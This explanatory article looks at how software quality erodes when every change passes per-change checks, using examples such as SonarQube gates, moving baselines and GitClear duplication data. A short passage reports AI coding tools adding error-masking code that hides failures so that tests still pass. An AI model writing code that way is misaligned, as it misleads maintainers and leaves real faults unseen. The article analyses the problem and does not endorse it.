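# Codebase-wide quality erosion that per-change checks miss in AI-assisted development

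## Changes, checks and the quality of a whole codebase

A codebase is all the source code of one software system at a given moment. Developers rarely rewrite a whole codebase and instead alter it through changes. A change is a proposed edit that a team reviews and then accepts or rejects as a unit. On GitHub, the main hosting service for source code, a change is called a pull request. Google calls it a changelist, meaning one self-contained edit that a developer has submitted or is putting through review.

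Erosion is a lasting decline in some quality of the whole codebase over many accepted changes. Each change may pass its tests and satisfy its reviewer, yet the code can still become slower, harder to work on or easier to attack. Researchers described such declines in the 1970s, when people wrote every line by hand. Erosion matters more now because AI systems write much of the new code at some companies and because there are far more changes.

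### From request to merge

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to pay with gift cards. A developer takes a private copy of the codebase, edits perhaps three files and submits the difference between the old text and the new, which is called the change. The change must pass several per-change checks before it becomes part of the shop's code. A per-change check is any test, scan or review that decides whether one change is accepted.

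Automated tests usually run first. A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the one its author expected. For example, a test might check that a 50-euro card has 20 euros left after a 30-euro order. The developer writes a few tests for the new feature, and a server runs them together with the older ones, which check the shop's existing features. A pass means that the software behaved as expected in the cases the tests cover. It doesn't show whether the checkout page now loads more slowly, unless a test measures that, or whether the codebase already contained a function that subtracts a payment from a balance.

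Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They search for patterns that often go with faults, such as a variable that may be empty when the program uses it, or user input that reaches the database unfiltered. Each match produces a warning, which may turn out to be harmless. Many teams show only the warnings on lines that a change touches, since an old codebase can have thousands of warnings that nobody plans to fix.

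Then a colleague reads the change. Reviewers who use *Critique*, Google's review tool, can go from the edited lines to the test results or the surrounding code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied the practice at Google through 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. The median change altered 24 lines, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. Greiler writes in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* that one approval is generally enough if the reviewers include someone who owns that part of the code and someone with a certificate in the programming language. She puts the average duration of a review at four hours.

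Google's written standard is that reviewers should approve a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it is imperfect. Google also warns that codebases often degrade through small losses of code health, especially when a team is short of time. Reviewers therefore have to judge a couple of dozen lines by their effect on the whole system.

Some companies have added an AI reviewer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how a version of the company's Claude model checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. After running it on past changes, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents.

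Once the checks pass and the reviewer approves, the developer merges the change. The gift-card code is now part of the shop's codebase, and the next change starts from that codebase.

### What quality means for the whole

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Tests help check whether code works. Whether another engineer can understand it and build on it is harder to check on one change, because that depends on the surrounding code. For example, a developer who later wants gift cards to expire has to find every place where the shop's code handles them. The job takes an hour if there is one such place, but a day if there are six slightly different versions, and the developer may still leave one of them wrong. Ease of modification is therefore a property of the whole codebase, not of any single change.

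Speed and security can also be qualities of the whole codebase. A program's start-up time is the sum of the time each of its parts takes to start. How exposed a system is to attack depends on what an intruder can reach by moving from one part to another, even though each part may look sound by itself.

None of these properties has a single agreed measure, so researchers use stand-ins. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked static-analysis warnings, code complexity and the density of duplicate lines across whole projects. Tools can count all three, and they are related to how hard the code is to work with. But a project can gain warnings without becoming harder to change, and it can also become harder to change without gaining warnings.

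Users see very little of this. A customer notices whether the gift card worked, but can't tell whether the code behind it exists once or six times. The programmer Ward Cunningham (1992) wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, about his own investment portfolio software, that immature code may work fine and be "completely acceptable to the customer", but that too much of it makes a program impossible to master. The decline affects users late and indirectly, as new features take longer to appear and repairs start to cause new faults. A loss of security may have no visible sign until somebody exploits it.

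### Accounts of the decline before AI

In 1969 Meir Lehman studied how IBM, his employer, wrote software. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) recounts that IBM kept the study confidential and did nothing with it. Lehman kept working with data on OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system, and in a 1974 lecture he drew three general statements from its history, which he called laws. By 1996 there were eight. They apply to programs that do a job in the real world, such as an accounting system, but not to programs like a square root routine.

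Lehman's law of increasing complexity bears most directly on erosion. In its 1996 wording, given in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, the law states that the complexity of an evolving program increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". Developers layer one adaptation on top of another, and the dependencies between the parts multiply without any plan. The effort a team puts into cleaning up isn't available for new features, but if the team skips the cleanup, each new feature becomes harder to add. Lehman concluded that a system's growth slows with age either way.

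The computer scientist David Parnas reached a similar view by looking at design in *Software Aging* (1994). He argued that a program can age because nobody changes it while expectations rise. He remarked that his first software product, built in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it. Programs also age through the changes people make to them, which is the kind of aging relevant to erosion. A designer usually starts from a simple concept, and then someone who doesn't know that concept makes a change inconsistent with it, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". From then on, maintainers have to know both the original rule and the exception. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program.

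He also explained why ageing programs grow. The easiest way to add a feature is to add new code, because modifying existing code requires somebody to understand it first. As the program grows, a change that once affected one or two places affects many, and those places become harder to find. The program also gets slower, both because it is larger and because developers who no longer understand the design make changes that slow it down.

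The evidence for an inevitable decline is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Lehman conceded that he and his colleagues had examined about five systems, with some twenty data points in the best case, and that intuition had played a strong part in his choice of the word. Herraiz and colleagues later compared nine studies of open-source software. All nine confirmed that programs in use keep changing and growing, but eight rejected the law of increasing complexity, at least in part. The one that upheld it was a qualitative review of eight projects.

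Most of those eight rejections rest on the indirect test that growth should slow down if complexity makes every addition harder. Researchers who counted lines of code found that growth had sped up in the Linux kernel and other projects. But a project can also grow faster because more people join it, whatever state its code is in. Two of the studies did measure complexity itself and still came out against the law, so the objection is serious. The law is still hard to refute outright because it makes an exception for projects where people work to keep complexity down, which may have happened where complexity stayed flat. The safest reading is that change tends to wear down structure and that maintenance can counter it. A codebase's age alone doesn't show whether it has eroded, so erosion has to be measured.

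### Debt and erosion

Cunningham's 1992 report is best known for comparing shipping first-time code to going into debt. He wrote that a little debt speeds development as long as the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite, and that the time developers lose to not-quite-right code is the interest. His team had rewritten the mature sections of its program many times, a process he called consolidation. He warned that without consolidation, the debt could bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

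Programmers soon used "technical debt" for more than first versions. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, says there are many reasons to take it on, "not all bad", and attributes it to the tension between good engineering practice and other pressures, such as a shipping date. A team can take on this kind of debt knowingly. If the shop's developer copies the payment code to have gift cards ready by December, and notes that the copy must be removed in January, the team can later review that decision.

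Erosion can happen without such a decision. Over two years, twenty developers might each write a small function to format a price because none of them knew about the others' versions. Nobody chose to have twenty, no deadline forced it, and nobody recorded that nineteen should be removed. Debt and erosion overlap, since shortcuts that nobody fixes also leave the codebase worse, and people often call the result "debt" however it came about. But while a team can list the shortcuts it took on purpose, somebody has to examine the whole codebase to find the twenty functions.

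### How much of the code AI now writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company by April 2026, with engineers approving it (Pichai, 2026). He gave a figure of 50% for the previous autumn, and in October 2024 he had told investors that the share was more than a quarter (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic puts the share at more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have cited 90% or more for a wider count that includes scripts and experiments. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and these figures are self-reported.

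The shares look lower in other data. GitClear, a firm that analyses code repositories, and GitKraken, which makes tools for developers, examined 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits in that data, and that duplicated code rose markedly. (A commit is one saved step of editing; a pull request may contain several.) A study in *Science*, which Fortune (2026) summarised in January, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub.

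These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. A commit counts once whether it contains two lines or two thousand, so a quarter of commits could be much more or less than a quarter of the code. Google and Anthropic are also unusual employers, with early access to the strongest models.

The volume of code has risen along with the share. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also cites GitHub-wide figures of about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

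AI tools also do different work within a change than they used to. Earlier code-completion tools used the immediate context to suggest the next line or few lines as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored the suggestion. Chat assistants produced longer pieces, which the developer copied into the editor. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human intervention. He et al. describe how the agent in Cursor, a widely used code editor, searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, while the developer mainly supervises. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it.

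For the gift-card change, this changes when a person first reads the code. With completion, the developer saw each line as it went in, but with an agent, the developer may first see a finished change across many files, with its tests already passing. Such changes do well at the per-change checks. He and colleagues cite a study of 567 pull requests generated by the agent Claude Code, 83.8% of which were merged. They point out that a high acceptance rate does not show what happens to a project's quality as such changes accumulate over months.

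## How a codebase gets worse when every change passes

A high acceptance rate doesn't measure erosion, because it describes decisions about single changes rather than the codebase that results from them. S0 is the starting codebase, and each accepted change produces the next version, so n accepted changes produce Sn. A rejected change leaves the codebase as it was. Q is a measurement of one whole version, such as the start-up time of S40 or its number of duplicated lines. The checks have missed erosion if they accepted every change from S0 to Sn and Q is lastingly worse at Sn than at S0.

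There is no contradiction in that. The checks answered n questions, each about a single step, and possibly nobody ever compared Sn with S0.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent write a program from a specification, then extend it to meet a new specification each round, for three to eight rounds. The agent starts each round from the code it left in the last one, without the earlier conversation, so it has to build on any earlier poor choices. Over these runs, the share of the program's complexity that sat in its most complex functions rose 77% of the time. However, the researchers kept their tests hidden and carried the code forward whether or not it passed, and the best agent passed every test in only 14.8% of rounds. The result is good evidence that quality tends to fall when agents keep extending their own code, but weaker evidence about how much of that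 decline per-change checks would miss.

### When a check runs and what it looks at

A check that runs on every change can still cover the whole codebase, because timing and scope are separate choices. Apiumhub, a software company, describes "triggered" checks as those that run on a particular event, such as a developer starting the tests, and contrasts them with continual ones. *Building evolutionary architectures* also distinguishes atomic checks, which test one aspect of a system, from holistic ones, which test several together. Neither distinction specifies how much code a check covers. For example, a tool that verifies data types across an entire codebase is atomic because it tests only one aspect.

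Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during tests, can be checked for a single change or for the whole project. One project's settings file on Code Climate, a code-quality site, contains a rule for each. The first requires tests to cover 90% of the lines in the change, perhaps thirty lines in all. The second runs at the same time on the same pull request and doesn't allow coverage of the whole project to drop more than 1% below its level before the change.

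So a per-change check can measure a codebase-wide property. Erosion gets through for more specific reasons, and there are five of them.

### Checks that look only at the edited lines

SonarQube, a static-analysis tool made by Sonar, has a "quality gate", a list of conditions that code must meet to pass. According to Sonar's *Understanding quality gates*, a condition can apply to new code or to the whole codebase, but SonarQube uses only the new-code conditions for a pull request. The four default new-code conditions are that the change introduces no new issues, someone has reviewed any security-sensitive code, tests cover at least 80% of the new lines, and at most 3% of the new lines are duplicates.

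Sonar gives sensible reasons for focusing its quality gate on new code. Responsibility is clearest for code that somebody has just written, and that code is quickest to fix. A gate that fails because of ten-year-old code, which the team can't fix within the current change, mostly creates paperwork. The company says its approach emphasises "non-deterioration of the codebase".

A 3% limit on duplicated lines in each change can still let the duplicated share of the whole codebase rise. Suppose a codebase has 100,000 lines, of which 1,000 (1%) are duplicates. A hundred changes then add 1,000 lines each, of which 29 (2.9%) are duplicates. Every change passes, but together they add 2,900 duplicated lines, bringing the total to 3,900, nearly four times the original number. The codebase has also doubled in size, so its duplicated share has risen from 1% to 1.95%.

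The duplicated share keeps rising towards 2.9% as more such changes arrive, because new code makes up a growing part of the codebase. If the codebase had started at 5%, the same hundred changes would have brought it down to 3.95%. Under a limit on new code, every codebase moves towards the duplication rate of the code developers actually add, so a neglected codebase improves and a clean one gets worse. The figure of 3,900 also counts only the added copies. If each copy repeats a different stretch of old code that was previously unique, that stretch becomes a duplicate too. Counting both gives 6,800 lines, or 3.4% of the codebase, which is over the limit even though every change met it.

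Small changes can be exempt from the limit. By default, SonarQube ignores the duplication and coverage conditions when a change has fewer than 20 new lines, because a few lines can change the percentage a lot. A hundred changes that each add 19 copied lines would add 1,900 duplicated lines without the duplication condition ever applying. Changes of about this size are not unusual, since the median change at Google altered 24 lines.

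Sonar recognised that checking only new code might not be enough when AI writes it. Sonar's *Quality gates for AI code* called it "essential to also apply conditions to Overall Code", and the company's gate for AI-written code added three such conditions, two on security and one on reliability. None of the three measured duplication or ease of modification. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* describes the replacement in version 2026.5, which has six conditions, all on new code, though teams can still add their own for the whole codebase. Unlike the default gate, the new one lets through new maintainability issues of low severity. Sonar says it designed the new gate to balance protection with speed of development.

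### Tolerances that move with the baseline

A check that measures the whole codebase can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose the gift-card shop takes 400 ms to start. The team measures the whole program's start-up time for every change and rejects any change that makes it more than 1% slower than the previous version. If a hundred changes in a row each slow start-up by 0.9%, they all pass, and the shop then takes about 980 ms to start.

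Each change slows start-up by 0.9% and passes. The first raises the start-up time from 400 ms to 403.6 ms, which becomes the baseline for the second. The slowdowns compound, so after n changes the start-up time is 400 × 1.009ⁿ ms.

| Changes proposed | Start-up time, compared with previous version | Start-up time, compared with the original 400 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403.6 ms | 403.6 ms |
| 2 | 407.2 ms | 403.6 ms (second change rejected) |
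| 10 | 437.5 ms | 403.6 ms |
| 50 | 626 ms | 403.6 ms |
| 100 | 980 ms | 403.6 ms |

With a fixed baseline, the same 1% limit means no version may take longer than 404 ms. The second change would bring the time to 407.2 ms, so it fails, as does every later change of that kind until somebody makes the program faster. The two rules differ only in the version they compare with.

Moving baselines are common in practice. Codecov measures test coverage, and its *Status Checks* explains that by default it compares a pull request's coverage with that of the version the change was based on. A team can let coverage drop by a set amount without failing the check. The project on Code Climate allows a 1% drop. It also requires 90% coverage of changed lines, which helps prevent a long decline in coverage but can't stop one caused by developers deleting old tests.

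With a fixed baseline, the second change fails, and somebody has to decide openly whether gift cards are worth another 4 ms. With a moving baseline, that decision never comes up. Many teams would still find the fixed baseline unfair, because the second change fails partly for slowness that the first one added, and the second may be the more useful of the two. An older version of Sonar's *Quality gates* documentation even told users that conditions "must use differential values".

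### Losses smaller than the noise

Measurements vary even when the code stays the same. The shop might start in 398 ms on one run and 405 ms on the next because the machine was busy with something else. If a change adds 1 ms, comparing one run before it with one run after isn't enough to distinguish the slowdown from this normal variation.

A team that sets a 1% tolerance knows what it is allowing, but here nobody sees the loss, not even a reviewer who would have objected to it. In practice the two problems make each other worse. Codecov's *Common recipe list* advises projects with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on another with no change to the code, to choose their tolerance according to how flaky the tests are. Its example allows a 10% drop. A project with unreliable measurements therefore permits real losses as large as its measurement errors, and each new loss is measured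 against a baseline that earlier losses have already lowered.

An old baseline also helps here. A one-millisecond slowdown from a single change is too small to distinguish from measurement noise, but a hundred such changes add 100 ms, which is clear when the team compares today's version with last year's.

### Harm between distant parts

Two pieces of code can each look fine and still cause damage through how they relate. Suppose a developer makes a shop's payment code call the customer-account code to find out who owns a gift card. Months later, another developer makes the account code call the payment code to show the card's balance on the account page. Each reviewer sees an ordinary one-line call, but together the two lines form a dependency cycle, where each part depends on the other. Nobody can then test, replace or fully understand one part without the other.

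Such cycles are a problem for unit testing, according to a Rust programmer who blogs as pdh11. Unit tests, which test one small part at a time, resemble a proof by structural induction. Such a proof starts with the parts that depend on nothing and works upwards, relying at each level on what it has already established. Every part of a cycle depends on another part of it, so there is none to start from.

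An experienced reviewer might remember the earlier call when only two parts are involved, but a cycle can run through ten, with each link added by a different person in a different year. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the codebase. Fifty parts make 1,225 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and a change to one part can affect its relation to any of the others. Even a reviewer who carefully reads every changed line won't see the line in an unchanged file that makes the new one harmful.

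### Work that nobody did

When nobody does the upkeep that Lehman's law of increasing complexity allows for, there is no change for a check to reject.

In an example from Orlanski and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program for an eight-round task called forge, and the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The first version read the user's command-line options through a standard library. Later code used a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. A short helper function could have replaced the repetition, but the agent never wrote one.

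It is hard to say which change a reviewer should have rejected. If options are added one at a time, the second hardly justifies a helper function, and the seventh follows the pattern of the six already accepted. Each check compares the old version with the proposed one, so the better, tidied-up version is never part of the comparison.

Programmers have long tried to close this gap by tidying code whenever they change it. In *The Boy Scout Rule*, Martin borrows the scouts' principle of leaving a campground cleaner than they found it, and asks developers to "check a module in cleaner than when you checked it out". A tool can enforce this rule for a measurable property. Codecov, for example, lists a setting intended to make every pull request raise coverage. General cleanliness has no such measure, and developers will soon resent a reviewer who demands extra tidying when they are fixing a typo.

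A codebase can get worse even with no changes at all, as in the ageing that Parnas attributed to rising expectations. S stays the same but Q falls, because Q also depends on the world around the software. Per-change checks miss this decline because they run only when somebody proposes a change.

### Rules that hold by induction

This kind of erosion can be prevented if the property to be protected can be stated as an exact rule about the whole codebase, one that is either true or false of any given version. Suppose S0 satisfies the rule, and a check tests the rule on the whole codebase as it would be after each proposed change, rejecting any change that fails. By induction, every version from S1 to Sn then satisfies the rule too, however many changes there are and whoever or whatever wrote them. Small losses can't add up to a violation, because the check rejects the change that would complete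 it.

The argument is sound, and some teams have built their process on it. In *Repos that always pass their tests*, Cipriani (2022) recounts that Graydon Hoare, the creator of the programming language Rust, wrote in 2014 about a system his team had built around 2001. The system was meant to enforce what Hoare called the Not Rocket Science Rule: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". Here the rule about each version is that all tests pass.

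The guarantee depends on testing the codebase as it will be after the merge. *Homu*, an introduction to the tool of that name, gives the example of one pull request that renames a function called bifurcate and another that adds a call to bifurcate under its old name. Each passes its tests against the current codebase, but merging both breaks the codebase because the call refers to a function that no longer exists. Many teams are exposed to this problem because they merge a change and then test the main codebase, which bors' *What does homu do?* describes as the usual sequence. Homu instead combines the change with the latest accepted version and tests the combination, which becomes the new version only if everything passes.

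Verifying changes one at a time is slow. *Making never break the build scale*, by the trading firm Jane Street, explains that if verifying one change takes m minutes and n changes are waiting, a strict queue needs at least m × n minutes. A full build at Jane Street took two hours or more, so a strict queue could handle at most twelve changes a day, while developers were submitting hundreds a week. Some changes waited 24 hours. The firm sped up its builds and began testing several changes together. If a batch passes, the induction still works because the rule holds for the version after the batch, although nobody has tested the versions in between. If a batch fails, somebody has to find what caused the failure. Jane Street also moved review ahead of integration, so that developers merged a whole feature at once, and the number of requests fell to thirty or forty a week. Even so, the firm expected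 its approach to stop working if the team grew by a factor of ten or a hundred. Coding agents can increase the number of changes even if the team doesn't grow.

The rule must also stay the same from one version to the next. Tests are usually part of the codebase, so a change can edit or delete them. "All tests pass" is then true of both S1 and S50, but the tests may check less at S50. And the result must be reliable, since a flaky test can pass a version that breaks the rule.

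Where these conditions hold, induction closes several of the gaps above. It also works for numerical limits, as long as they are fixed. "Start-up takes at most 404 ms" is a rule about a whole version, and the fixed baseline in the start-up example relies on the same argument. A moving baseline gives a much weaker guarantee. If no change may add more than 1%, the shop's start-up time after a hundred changes can be at most 400 × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 1,082 ms. A fixed limit can also force some of the missing clean-up. If no function may exceed 100 lines, the change that would take the main function to 101 fails, and its author has to split the function.

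The absence of dependency cycles suits this treatment well because a program can list which parts call which, follow the links and report with certainty whether any path returns to its start. Cargo, the standard package manager for Rust, effectively rules out cycles between crates, which are Rust's libraries. pdh11 points out that Cargo does not prevent cycles between modules inside a single crate, so a developer who wants to rule those out needs another tool.

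Sound design is poorly suited to per-change checks because nobody can write it down as a rule. Whether a design is sound depends partly on requirements that don't exist yet. For example, one of the tasks set by Orlanski and colleagues is to build a code search tool. In the first round, the tool only has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files, and a program that hard-codes everything about Python works well. The second round adds JavaScript and C++, the third requires searches by the code's grammatical structure, and the fifth adds three more languages. The hard-coded design then needs repeated rewrites. A check at the end of round one would have needed the specification for round five to detect the problem.

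Teams enforce exact rules as proxies for good design, but a change can satisfy a rule while making the design worse. For example, Cargo refuses to build two Rust crates that depend on each other. A developer can fix this by moving the code both crates need into a third crate, which improves the structure, or by merging the two crates into one. Cargo accepts the merged crate because the cycle is now between modules, which it doesn't check. Every version satisfies the rule against cycles between crates, but the merged code is more tangled than before.

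### Kahn's small decisions

The economist Kahn (1966) described the general problem in *The tyranny of small decisions*. He argued that many small choices can add up to a large outcome that the people making them never chose and would not necessarily have voted for. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca in New York State, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. The train ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line lost money and closed in May 1959, and the travellers who had been avoiding it were dismayed to lose it.

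The shop's start-up time rose to 980 ms in the same way. Reviewers accepted a hundred changes that each slowed it by 0.9%, and nobody asked them whether 980 ms was acceptable.

The ecologist William Odum applied the idea beyond markets, to cases closer to software. Odum (1982) wrote in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* that almost half of the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as hundreds of small tracts were converted. Nobody planned this, and he thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. The railway company in Ithaca explicitly decided to close the line, but the marshes were lost gradually without any such decision, as quality is in a codebase.

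The comparison fails in some important ways. Kahn's travellers were strangers who could not act together, and no authority approved each journey. A codebase usually has an owner who can refuse any change, and version control that records each change's author and date. Erosion is therefore easier to prevent than the loss of a railway, and harder to excuse. It is also easier to undo than the loss of a marsh, because version control keeps every past version, although returning to last year's version would also remove a year of features.

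Kahn's argument also requires that people would have rejected the large outcome if given the choice. That is plausible for Ithaca, given how dismayed the commuters were, but for software it needs checking case by case. A team that compares the shop's 980 ms start-up time with the hundred features it gained may decide that it would have accepted the trade-off. Start-up has still become slower, but the team hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

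## Duplication, churn and missing refactoring

A team can measure start-up time with a clock, but before it can measure duplication it has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Suppose two developers at the gift-card shop each write a function that turns an amount in cents into a price for customers to read:

```
def format_price(cents):
    return f"{cents / 100:.2f} EUR"

def show_amount(cents):
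    euros, rest = divmod(cents, 100)
    return str(euros) + "." + str(rest).zfill(2) + " EUR"
```

Both functions turn 1250 into "12.50 EUR". Each would pass a test on ordinary prices and satisfy a reviewer who had never seen the other. For a refund of 50 cents, which the shop stores as −50, the first produces "-0.50 EUR" and the second "-1.50 EUR", because Python's divmod rounds the number of whole euros down to −1. The second function duplicates the first but shares almost no text with it, and its fault appears only on refunds.

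### Four types of clone

A clone is a piece of code that repeats another piece, and researchers usually sort clones into four types. A Type 1 clone is an exact copy apart from spacing and comments. A Type 2 clone also has different names or values, such as a copy of format_price that renames "cents" to "amount". A Type 3 clone also has a few lines added, removed or altered. Type 4 clones do the same job in different text, as format_price and show_amount do for ordinary prices, and can arise without any copying.

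The simplest detectors slide a window of, for example, five lines over the code, compute a fingerprint for each window and list the fingerprints that occur more than once. This finds Type 1 clones if the detector ignores spacing and comments. To find Type 2 clones, the detector replaces every name with the same placeholder before comparing. To find Type 3 clones, it must tolerate some differences, for example by comparing the grammatical structure of two functions and accepting an 80% match. More tolerance produces more false matches, because short pieces of ordinary code often look alike.

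No program can decide for every pair of functions whether they do the same thing, so tools for Type 4 clones estimate it. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) used models trained on code to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar jobs get similar lists. A similarity score near 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. The 50 projects had about 20,000 functions each before ChatGPT appeared, or some 200 million pairs per project. That was too many to compare, so the researchers looked up only the 20 nearest neighbours of each function. They chose 20 because it found about 95% of the close pairs in a smaller trial.

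Most figures on AI and duplication come from tools that match lines or other pieces of text, and those tools miss Type 4 clones. Many also ignore short matches. A detector with a five-line minimum wouldn't report a second format_price even if it were an exact copy.

### Churn and moved lines

Unlike duplication, which describes the codebase at one moment, churn describes what happens to new code soon after developers add it. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), the first of GitClear's reports on AI and code quality, counts a line as churn if developers revert or substantially revise it within two weeks of pushing it to the shared repository.

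GitClear also counts moved lines, which a developer cuts from one place and pastes unchanged into another file or function. It treats these as a sign of refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Developers who want to reuse code often move it out of the feature they wrote it for and into a module that other features can call. GitClear counts a line as copied if it appears in several files or functions within a single commit.

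Each of the three measures can change while the others stay the same:

| Edit to the shop's code | Clones in the codebase | Churn | Moved lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an old function into a second file and keep both | More | Same | Same |
| Rewrite Monday's new code on Friday | Same | More | Same |
| Cut an old function out of the checkout file and put it in a shared module | Same | Same | More |
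| Delete five old copies of a function and call the sixth instead | Fewer | Same | Same |

The last edit is probably the most useful refactoring in the table, but GitClear would record it mainly as deleted lines and none of it as moved lines. A fall in moved lines therefore suggests less refactoring but doesn't measure it directly.

GitClear's count of copied lines also misses some cloning. It includes lines only when both copies arrive in the same commit, so a function that repeats code from last year counts as newly added. The twenty price functions that twenty developers wrote over two years would add no copied lines. Harding and Kloster acknowledge this limit and guess that the full volume of copying might be about double what they counted.

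### GitClear's figures from 2020 to 2026

For the 2024 report, Harding and Kloster classified 153 million changed lines that developers wrote between January 2020 and December 2023. The code came from commercial customers such as Verizon and popular open-source projects such as Facebook's React. They left out trivial changes, such as altered spacing, and reported each type of edit as a share of all changed lines. Their figures for 2024 are a forecast, which an OpenAI model produced by fitting a quadratic curve to the existing data. GitClear's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, a later set of slides, has figures for 2025.

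| Share of changed lines | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (forecast) | 2025 (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 39.2% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Moved | 25.0% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Copied | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Churn | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% | 5.1% |

Harding and Kloster expected churn in 2024 to reach double its 2021 level, but it is still well short of that in the 2025 column. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since churn in 2022 is 3.3% in the slides and 4.0% in the first report. Within the slides, churn rose by about half in three years. Moved lines fell much faster than Harding and Kloster had expected.

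GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million changed lines, up to the end of 2024. Citing that report, the blogger Maric writes that copied lines rose from 8.3% of changes in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. Bowley's *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* says that moved lines fell 44% in one year, to below 10% in 2024. That year was also the first in which developers copied more lines than they moved.

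The 2025 report became known for much larger increases. GitClear advertised it with "4x more code cloning", and LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reported that blocks of five or more lines duplicating adjacent code increased eightfold during 2024 and tenfold over two years. These increases in the number of blocks are consistent with the share of copied lines growing by a factor of about 1.5. If such blocks were rare in 2022, ten times as many could still be a small part of the code.

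The fourfold and eightfold figures are harder to reconcile. If the volume of code had doubled, an eightfold rise in the number of blocks would be a fourfold rise in their rate. Different starting years could also explain the gap. GitClear's summary gives neither a starting year nor a denominator for "4x", so both explanations are guesses.

GitClear's next study, published with GitKraken, casts doubt on the size of the eightfold increase. It analysed 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026, and the news site ITWeb dates its publication to June 2026. LeadDev reports that duplication had risen by 81% from its level before AI, and that the study again counted repeats of at least five meaningful lines in a row. If duplication had grown eightfold in 2024 alone, it would then have had to fall by over three quarters to end up only 81% above its 2023 level. But Harding described duplication in 2026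 as still growing, only more slowly. GitClear must have changed its definition, denominator or sample between the two studies. An 81% increase is already large, and it is the better figure to use.

The 2026 study also measured reuse and upkeep. Moved lines fell by 70%. "Legacy refactoring", GitClear's term for changes that update or remove code unchanged for over a year, fell by 74% from 2023. Calls to other functions in new commits fell by 35%, which fits Harding's description of AI tools that build a new package for each request when they could have used an existing one.

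Error masking, which GitClear calls obfuscation, rose by 47%. Masking code hides signs of trouble, for example by catching every error and carrying on. If a gift-card service fails to respond, such code might show the customer a balance of zero, and tests that only check for crashes will pass. A later maintainer has to work out whether somebody had a reason for showing zero or an AI tool added the block to be safe. Harding found the breadth of the decline more surprising than the duplication, but called it encouraging that duplication and churn had begun to level off.

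### How much of the trend is due to AI

GitClear sells tools that measure code quality, and Harding and Kloster recommend those tools in their conclusion. The company therefore has a reason to prefer alarming numbers, and advertising "4x" without a starting year fits that incentive. GitClear was also careless with some of its figures. Its 2025 slides list 116 million lasting line changes over 29 million developer-years, or four lines per developer per year, which can't be right. On the other hand, GitClear published its definitions, its 2026 estimate of duplication is far below its earlier ones, and Harding volunteered that duplication was levelling off.

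The first report gives weak evidence that AI is the cause. Harding and Kloster found a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the use of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as developers type. But they had no measurements of Copilot's use in these repositories, so they assumed a prevalence of 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything else that grew faster in 2023 than in 2022 would have correlated with churn about as well.

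Their own assumptions also leave part of the decline unexplained. If Copilot users had written 10% of the code in 2022 and stopped moving lines altogether, while everyone else carried on as before, the moved share would have fallen from 24.8% to about 22.3%, but it fell to 20.5%. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Something else must have started the decline, even if AI tools continued it. Bowley suggests that layoffs at technology companies may have contributed, and a team that has lost people might well put off refactoring first.

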